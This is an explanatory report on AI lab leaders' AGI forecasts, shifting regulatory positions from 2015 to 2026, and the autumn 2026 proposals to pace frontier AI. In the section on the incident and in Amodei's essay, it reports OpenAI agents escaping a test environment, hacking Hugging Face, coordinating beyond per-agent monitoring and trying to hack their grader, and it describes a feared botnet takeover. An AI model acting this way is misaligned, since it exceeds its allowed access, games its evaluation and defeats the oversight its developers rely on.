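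Only Legg, Musk and Hassabis have a date in all three columns. The gap between their earliest and latest dates fell from at least seven years to one by 2023, and was two in late 2026. The 2023 and 2026 columns don't show that Hassabis and Amodei were further apart in early 2026. In January, the midpoint of Hassabis's range was 2033, six years later than Amodei's. By October it was early 2029, less than two years later than Amodei's.

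The forecast dates have converged because Hassabis, the cautious leader, moved his earlier while Amodei, one of the boldest, moved his later. Hassabis's midpoint came forward by more than four years between January and October 2026. Amodei's moved from early 2026 to mid-2027 between his 2023 and 2026 statements, though he had also started forecasting a more capable system. Legg's stayed the same. This comparison uses dates because the wait until AGI shortens even when a forecast doesn't change. A forecast of 2028 was seventeen years away in 2011 and is about two years away now.

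Hassabis and Amodei look further apart than they did in 2023 if their forecasts are compared by ratio. In 2023, Hassabis's midpoint implied a wait about two and a half times as long as Amodei's. In October 2026, Hassabis's wait was more than three times as long, if Amodei still holds his January date. The difference in calendar years probably matters more than the ratio to someone planning a law or a research programme.

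Some narrowing was also bound to happen. Nobody can forecast that AGI will arrive before today, so as the expected date approaches, the earliest forecasts can't get much earlier and the later ones move closer to them.

### Forecasts that have come due

AI forecasters have a long record of being too early. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

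Musk's near-term forecasts have the worst record in the table. He predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by mid-2025, and it was not. He also said that things would get "unstable or weird", which is harder to dispute. In 2024 he expected AI to outsmart the smartest person by 2025 or 2026, and at Davos in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. In his favour, AI is improving fast, so his repeated forecasts of "very soon" may be broadly right even if the year is wrong.

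Amodei's forecasts have been more accurate, though they also tend to be too early. In 2023 he forecast a model that would seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation, and this came roughly true on time. His forecast about software code came true at Anthropic well before it did elsewhere. The deadline for his Davos forecast about software engineers falls between July 2026 and January 2027. At OpenAI, agents were handling much longer tasks by the summer, but people still stepped in often. The deadline for his forecast of AI that surpasses people at everything is 2028.

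Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and it did. Fried reported, for example, that GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Altman's estimate of a "few thousand days" to superintelligence now looks long compared with his own company's plans.

Hassabis may have made the opposite mistake from Musk. In 2015 he thought AI worth worrying about was decades away, which was too long by his own latest estimate. Legg's forecast has changed the least, but a single event can't prove it wrong, because he has only ever given minimal AGI even odds of arriving by the end of 2028.

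### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The part of Amodei and Hassabis's disagreement that can already be tested concerns the loop they discussed at Davos. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first of its two dated goals, building an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days.

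Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result, and that the definition relied on qualifiers. It covers only well-defined tasks that a person steers and that last days, not months. These qualifiers do limit what the announcement shows, but they also apply to the work of most human interns.

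According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team closed its help sessions because attendance had dropped.

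Most of these are measures of effort, and research can speed up much less than effort does. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and agents make that part ten times faster. The project then takes 64% as long, which makes it about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would be less than 1.7 times faster, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, with computing power as another limit. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal.

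The company nevertheless concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output.

Amodei and Hassabis can both cite this in support of what they said at Davos. Amodei was right that coding would be automated first and that this would speed up research. Hassabis had said that choosing the question was much harder, and people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's next deadline, for a full AI researcher, is March 2028, which falls after the middle of Amodei's range and before the start of Hassabis's latest one.

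## How have their positions on regulation shifted since 2015?

The US Senate began questioning AI executives about chatbots in May 2023, and by early September 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. OpenAI plans to build a full AI researcher by March 2028, which would leave lawmakers less than half as much time as they have already spent. Lab leaders have asked for regulation for most of the time since May 2023, but their proposals differ greatly in how much power they give the government.

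A leader who "supports regulation" could mean any of four kinds of law. A transparency law makes a company publish its safety plans and report accidents, but leaves it free to release any model. An audit law also requires an outsider to check that the company follows its plans. A testing law with a veto lets the government keep a model off the market if it fails. A licensing law goes further by requiring a company to have permission, which can be revoked, to do the work at all.

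### 2015 to 2020: early calls for a regulator

Altman set out the most detailed early plan in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the sequel to his warning about superhuman machines. Besides the public research money he wanted that year, he thought all governments should regulate the development of such machines. He also thought the US would need a new agency to do so, because Washington had lost the technology industry's trust.

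Under Altman's proposal, regulators would look for groups that were training a superhuman machine or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how they worked. Beyond a certain checkpoint, a company might have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review its code, and have a person approve every round of self-improvement. Altman expected these safeguards to prevent only accidents, because "humans will always be the weak link". He relied on companies' need for funding to enforce the rules, since most investors and large companies don't want to break major laws.

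Sam Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, so the two men had discussed regulation before either worked at OpenAI. Their companies later disagreed over California's AI bills.

Musk's 2017 argument for a regulator still underlies most proposals. That July, he told US governors that a company that slows down for safety will have shareholders asking why its competitor is moving faster. A regulator can tell every company to pause at once, so that none falls behind by being careful. He was "against overregulation for sure" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*), but he thought rules written after a disaster would come too late.

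Pichai's call for regulation in January 2020 concerned more ordinary harms. He told an audience in Brussels that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation, and cited facial recognition and faked video as dangers. Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, reported that he thought existing privacy and medical-device rules could cover much of the field, while self-driving cars would need new ones. The European Union was weeks away from presenting its own plans, and Google had been fighting billions of euros in EU antitrust fines, so he had good reason to ask for a "proportionate" approach. He also wrote in the *Financial Times* that companies like his could not "let market forces decide how it will be used" (quoted in The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai says AI should be regulated, asks governments to step up*, 2020). In 2026, Zuckerberg argued nearly the opposite, that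 the market would make labs careful.

### 2023: licences, airplanes and a nuclear watchdog

Altman called for strict regulation at a U.S. Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. In the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asks each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke the rules. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape.

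Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but that one would be necessary as AI approached AGI. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, though he would have preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups and academic researchers would fall below the threshold. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency.

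Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation that inspects nuclear programmes. The new body would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. Because an AI model's abilities can't be measured as directly as a stock of uranium, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and electricity instead.

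More than three years before the slowdown debate of September 2026, the three founders also raised the possibility of pacing, in which leading labs would agree to limit the growth of AI capabilities to a certain rate per year. They did not support a complete halt, which they thought would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. They also did not want licences or audits for less capable models, whose risks they compared to those of other internet technologies.

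In testimony on July 25, 2023, Amodei compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if their makers design them badly. He asked for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests both during training and before release (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The first tests would cover biological, cyber and radiological weapons, and later ones could measure whether a system might escape control. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an existing agency that specialises in measurement, should oversee the testing.

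He was more open than Altman about the drawbacks of strict standards, telling the senators that they could cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He also admitted that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and wanted public money to improve it.

Altman and Amodei both wanted the government to be able to stop a model's release. Altman's proposed licence was stricter, but Amodei's proposed tests would have applied sooner, because Amodei expected AI to pose serious biological dangers within two to three years.

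That September, Senator Chuck Schumer invited more than twenty technology executives, campaigners and scholars to a closed meeting at the Capitol. He asked whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand, including Zuckerberg, Altman and Pichai. According to the Future of Life Institute, Musk told the senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". Raising a hand committed no one to a specific policy, because the question could cover anything from publishing safety advice to creating a licensing agency.

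### 2024: the fight over SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which gave the leaders a specific bill to support or oppose. It aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. It would apply to models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. Developers would have to write safety and security protocols, assess risks in detail, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. They would also need a way to shut their models down, and the state could sue a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

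The bill was much weaker than what Altman and Amodei had described to the Senate. It had no licensing scheme and did not require companies to get permission before training a model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Letter to CA state leadership* and called the bill the "bare minimum".

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, arguing that it would create legal uncertainty and that the federal government should regulate AI, ThePrint reported. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California an unattractive place to develop AI.

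Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to focus on punishing companies after a disaster and give up most of its power to penalise poor precautions beforehand. On August 21, after legislators had made some of the changes it wanted, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". It described the new text as halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed.

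Musk supported the bill more clearly. He posted on X on August 26 that it was a tough call but California should probably pass it, and that he had favoured AI regulation for more than 20 years. His company xAI was building a very large data centre to train its models, so the bill would probably have covered it too.

OpenAI's position did not strictly contradict Altman's testimony, since he had asked for a federal agency, not state ones. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so the choice was between California's rules and none. Anthropic's consistency is harder to defend. In 2023 Amodei wanted companies to prove a model safe before release, and a year later his company asked California to act only after harm had occurred. Amodei has since said he had "mixed feelings" because a law written too early could force companies to spend their effort on the wrong precautions. Anthropic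 had found that risk in its own voluntary policy, where a fixed list of requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work and matter very little.

The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, arguing that a law based on a model's cost would give the public a false sense of security because smaller models could be just as dangerous.

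### 2025: "disastrous"

OpenAI moved further from licensing after Donald Trump returned to the White House and rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI's Lehane suggested in March 2025 that companies could voluntarily let a federal institute review their models in return for protection from state rules. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for the country's lead in AI.

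In January 2025 Altman had predicted AGI during Trump's term, so the systems for which he had proposed licences were, by his own estimate, less than four years away. It would therefore be a weak defence for him to argue that he had only ever wanted approval for models approaching AGI.

Google's leaders also disagreed with one another. Legg said in 2025 that AI "can and should be regulated", while Pichai told that year's AI summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

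In the same months, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* in June 2025, calling it too blunt because it would remove the states' power to act before any national rule existed. He proposed a federal law requiring developers to publish their testing policies, and accepted that such a law could then replace state laws. He and Lehane both wanted a single national standard, but Amodei wanted states to be able to keep regulating AI until it was in force. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July.

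That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general AI models. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act.

Wiener had meanwhile returned with SB 53, a transparency law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the law requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. Companies have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law gives the state no power to approve or block a release.

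Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that labs would otherwise have "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", as quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*. Musk made a similar argument to the governors in 2017.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also asked California to protect small developers and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the state's environmental review law, which builders blame for long delays. The final version of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, largely met the concern about small firms with its $500 million threshold.

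### 2026: back to binding rules

In the spring, OpenAI was still asking for limits on states' power over it. In April it published a paper that proposed preparing for superintelligence by rethinking policies from taxes to the length of the working day, Goldman (2026) reported. Some critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The same month, OpenAI backed a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm and lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

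In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency was no longer enough. The main evidence he cited was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He wanted the US to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.
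- The government could block a release or reverse it if the risk was unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism.
- Either a government agency or private organisations that the government inspects could run the tests.
- Companies would have to secure their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents.

Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so Anthropic settled for transparency, and that the evidence was now strong enough for stricter rules. He did not mention his July 2023 Senate testimony, in which he had already asked for mandatory tests before release and compared AI to airplanes. With his 2026 proposal, he returned to that position after two years of asking for less. He added a more precise list of dangers and a warning that AI might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials"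 and need tougher treatment than airplanes.

OpenAI reached a similar position in stages by September. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) proposed "reverse federalism", in which states would pass matching laws until Congress adopted them as a national standard. Lehane wanted published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, but warned against a "patchwork of state laws" and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By then, OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois bill with mandatory outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

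The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models became public that month. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing, before release. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could create a "moat" around established firms, but that the protections might also be necessary.

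On September 9, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The rules would apply only to the few labs building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four more California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. One of the four, SB 813, would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Eight weeks earlier he had wanted states to stay out of technical reviews. He still preferred federal assessment, but he now thought California could start building the system.

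The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compared the proposal to the European rules that Brussels had just agreed to scale back. The article's list includes evaluation gates before deployment, but Lehane's post does not let the government veto a model that fails, the central feature of Amodei's plan. Lehane did write that safety should come first if labs could not meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth. Altman had not publicly withdrawn the word "disastrous", though his company's position now made it hard to defend.

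### China as an argument for rules and against them

Altman has cited competition with other countries both for and against regulation. In 2015 he expected "a little bit of regulation" to do no harm, because American companies had a huge head start. In 2023 he told the Senate that this lead, together with control over the supply of chips, could let the United States set standards that other countries would have to follow. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024 he presented the future as a choice between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments, and called for more data centres, better security, clearer export rules and an international body for AI safety. By 2025 he was citing this rivalry as his reason for rejecting government approval requirements.

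Lehane reversed the argument again in September 2026, writing that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone" because governments and the public will not adopt technology they don't trust.

Amodei's argument for chip export controls has changed much less. He told the Senate in 2023 that controlling the supply of chips would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, he wrote that more efficient methods made export controls more important, because a country that also had millions of chips would gain more from those methods. His 2026 essay asks Congress to tighten the controls and proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. He expects a nation three years behind in AI to be hopelessly outmatched militarily.

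Whether safety rules would make American labs lose the race depends on how much the rules delay them. Suppose the labs lead by twelve months and each safety review takes two. If a lab can train its next model during a review, the reviews delay its releases by two months and leave ten months of the lead. If training has to stop for every review, six reviews use up the lead. The tests during training that Amodei proposed in 2023 could require such pauses, so his case for strict rules depends heavily on export controls working.

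Huang, whose company loses sales because of US export controls on chips, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had pushed China to develop its own chips. In his 2024 letter on open-source AI, Zuckerberg similarly argued that keeping models closed would mainly disadvantage America and its allies, because Chinese spies could steal the models anyway.

In October 2025 Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese lab Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of the five American and British leaders in the table below had asked for a rule that strict. Zhang's signature does not bind Beijing or the other Chinese labs, but it weakens the assumption, which both sides tend to make, that Chinese labs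 would reject any limits.

### Positions by year

If a leader took no public position of his own, the table gives his company's. A dash means neither took a notable position on a law in that period.

| Leader | 2015–20 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | New agency; safeguards during development | Licences, tests before release and audits; a nuclear-style watchdog | Company opposed SB 1047 and preferred federal rules | Government approval "disastrous"; company resisted SB 53 | Company wanted mandatory national testing and outside assessment |
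| Amodei (Anthropic) | — | Mandatory tests before release; chip controls | Company sought changes to SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it | Transparency law; against a ban on state laws; company backed SB 53 | Outside tests with a government veto; tighter chip controls |
| Musk (xAI) | Regulator able to pause every company | Six-month pause | Supported SB 1047 | Company signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | — |
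| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Pichai wanted "proportionate" rules | International scientific panel, perhaps inspections later | Google raised concerns about SB 1047 | Legg favoured regulation; Google signed the EU code | Published proposals for international standards |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | — | Agreed that government had some role | Company raised concerns about SB 1047 | Company refused to sign the EU code | Coordination only if self-improving AI shows harmful behaviour |

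## How far do the slowdown proposals of autumn 2026 agree?

By early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted binding rules for the most capable models. Such rules could delay a release, but a lab could still develop its next model as fast as it liked. The labs' own employees had already asked for more in July, when *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement, which now has 1,171 signatures, said that the world lacked such tools and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, both signed. By December they were disagreeing in public about how to measure the automated research they wanted to slow.

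### The incident and the resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. Amodei cited an August investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". He said that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

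Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the cooperation was alarming because a safeguard that monitors each agent separately can miss a plan that several agents share.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in posts that Mok (2026) reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he heard the same people express fear.

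If Coxon is right, the leaders' public statements understate their fear, whereas critics usually suspect them of exaggerating it to advertise their products. He is only one witness, he had just broken with his employer, and outsiders cannot check what he heard. But Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, took a greater risk by publicly supporting him than by keeping quiet.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

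On September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this loop could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought companies should use AI to build its successors "very carefully, if at all".

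His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a group of agents with the same misalignment and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes, but it does not show how quickly their abilities will grow, so the date depends on his first reason. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents and that every lab should act as if this one had happened to it.

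Musk answered within hours, posting "Dario is right" and repeating his old warning that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman then wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Altman also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools.

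Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Hassabis had also agreed by that night, and Nadella by Monday. Huang had dissented two days before the essay, and Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after it.

These replies came quickly, so they are limited evidence of agreement. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, put the essay at 3,800 words, and Musk's three-word reply could endorse any part of it. Legg, Hassabis's colleague, was more guarded, calling the proposal "worth considering". Altman went furthest by making a promise that outsiders could check.

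### Why pace now and not in 2023?

Amodei did not sign the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in March 2023, and in his September essay he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense back then". He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes wrong. He wrote that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

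This is a good argument about alignment research, but extra time has other uses. Under the 2023 letter's proposal, labs and independent experts would have spent the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. This work resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and it did not depend on how capable the models were. In July 2023 he told the Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He now counts time for public debate among the benefits of pacing, and Congress could have used that time in 2023 as well. He could reply that rules written around GPT-4 might have targeted the wrong dangers, which was his worry about California's SB 1047.

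He still does not support a pause. Under his plan, training continues, but outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He therefore disagrees with the 2023 letter that Musk signed, although Musk said he was right.

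### Three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
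- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. Amodei committed the company to doing so and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf thinks the comparison fails because bank supervision works only when serious government penalties back it. In his longer critique, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

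In October, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose whether those conclusions depended on material Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bank supervisors also keep much of what they learn confidential, but they report to an agency that can act on it. METR could only tell the public that evidence had been withheld. To answer Karpf, Amodei would need a law, which he asked for in general terms in September and outlined in November.

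The second step is legally difficult because competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies could instead slow down separately, each following its own published policy. This is easier legally, but any of them could drop its policy when a competitor took the lead.

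The third step combines cooperation with China and pressure on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. He told CBS News that his position on China was "hawkish". Shultz (2026) quotes this remark in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and accuses him of agitating for a cold war over AI.

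As in 2023, Amodei expects chip controls to give American labs room to be careful. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to refuse an agreed limit on progress. Chinese leaders may see such a limit as a way to keep their labs in second place, particularly while the United States is denying them chips. Amodei is betting that both governments fear losing control of AI enough to cooperate anyway.

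### The five principles

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published a further proposal. Amodei's was an early outline of a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace overall capability growth. Alongside the outline, he announced voluntary measures at Anthropic, including a delay to its next big training run.

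The first two principles largely continue his June proposal for outside tests, and the third turns Anthropic's commitment into an obligation for everyone. The last two are new to his legislative proposals. The speed limit covers only progress that AI systems make on their own successors. Pacing covers capabilities however a company obtains them, so it would apply even to a lab that progressed rapidly by using human researchers and more chips.

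In 2025 he also accepted that a federal transparency law could replace state laws. Now he wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He wants companies that comply with the new law to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he rejects the view that liability is enough without regulation. OpenAI's Lehane warned in July against a patchwork of state laws, so the two companies could still disagree over whether a federal bill on pacing should let states add their own rules.

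The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the plan's underlying belief that careful companies can make AI's risks "very small". He says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection matters for pacing because extra time helps only if a year or two of work can solve the problem. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

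### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman went further than Amodei on one point. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

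They proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quoted in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay. The first is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a lab should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

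According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), their stated reason is that even a "perfectly aligned AI" may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. In 2025 Altman had suggested solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. By November 2026 he no longer thought that solving alignment would be enough. Amodei's November essay is more hopeful, since it treats the danger as something that careful building can mostly remove.

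The two plans also differ in that Amodei's mainly limits how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman's limits the level it reaches. Suppose researchers could score a model's general ability and today's best scored 100. Under a speed limit of 10 points a year and nothing else, a lab could reach 200 in ten years even if nobody understood its models by then. Under a ceiling of 120 and nothing else, a lab could race to 120 next month, but would have to stay there until it had shown its safeguards. Each rule addresses a weakness in the other, so a law could combine them. Amodei's plan already contains something like a ceiling, because outside evaluators have to confirm that a company has taken enough care.

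OpenAI's plan is much less specific. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A requirement to show safeguards first would be a real restriction if somebody enforced it, so Downes was too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". But Altman complained in 2023 that the call for a pause lacked detail about where to pause, and his own proposal has the same gap.

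Altman and Brockman argued that labs need shared rules so that careful ones do not fall behind. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. Musk used the same argument in 2017 to call for a regulator. Altman and Brockman may not agree with each other on the details. Altman told *The New York Times* on November 18 that they both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

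### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours perplexity, which Altman and Brockman called their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026) had proposed it as a shared measure and published OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict each next word of a text from the words before it. Perplexity measures how well it does this. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave the correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of these is 1/64. Because there are four words, the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.83 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. AI researchers often quote the "loss" instead, which is the logarithm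 of the perplexity and therefore rises and falls with it.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is mathematically the same as building a predictor. A word the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a word at one quarter takes two, so the four words above take six bits. A better predictor would store them in fewer. He argues that most of what people do with AI is harnessing the intelligence that comes from this process.

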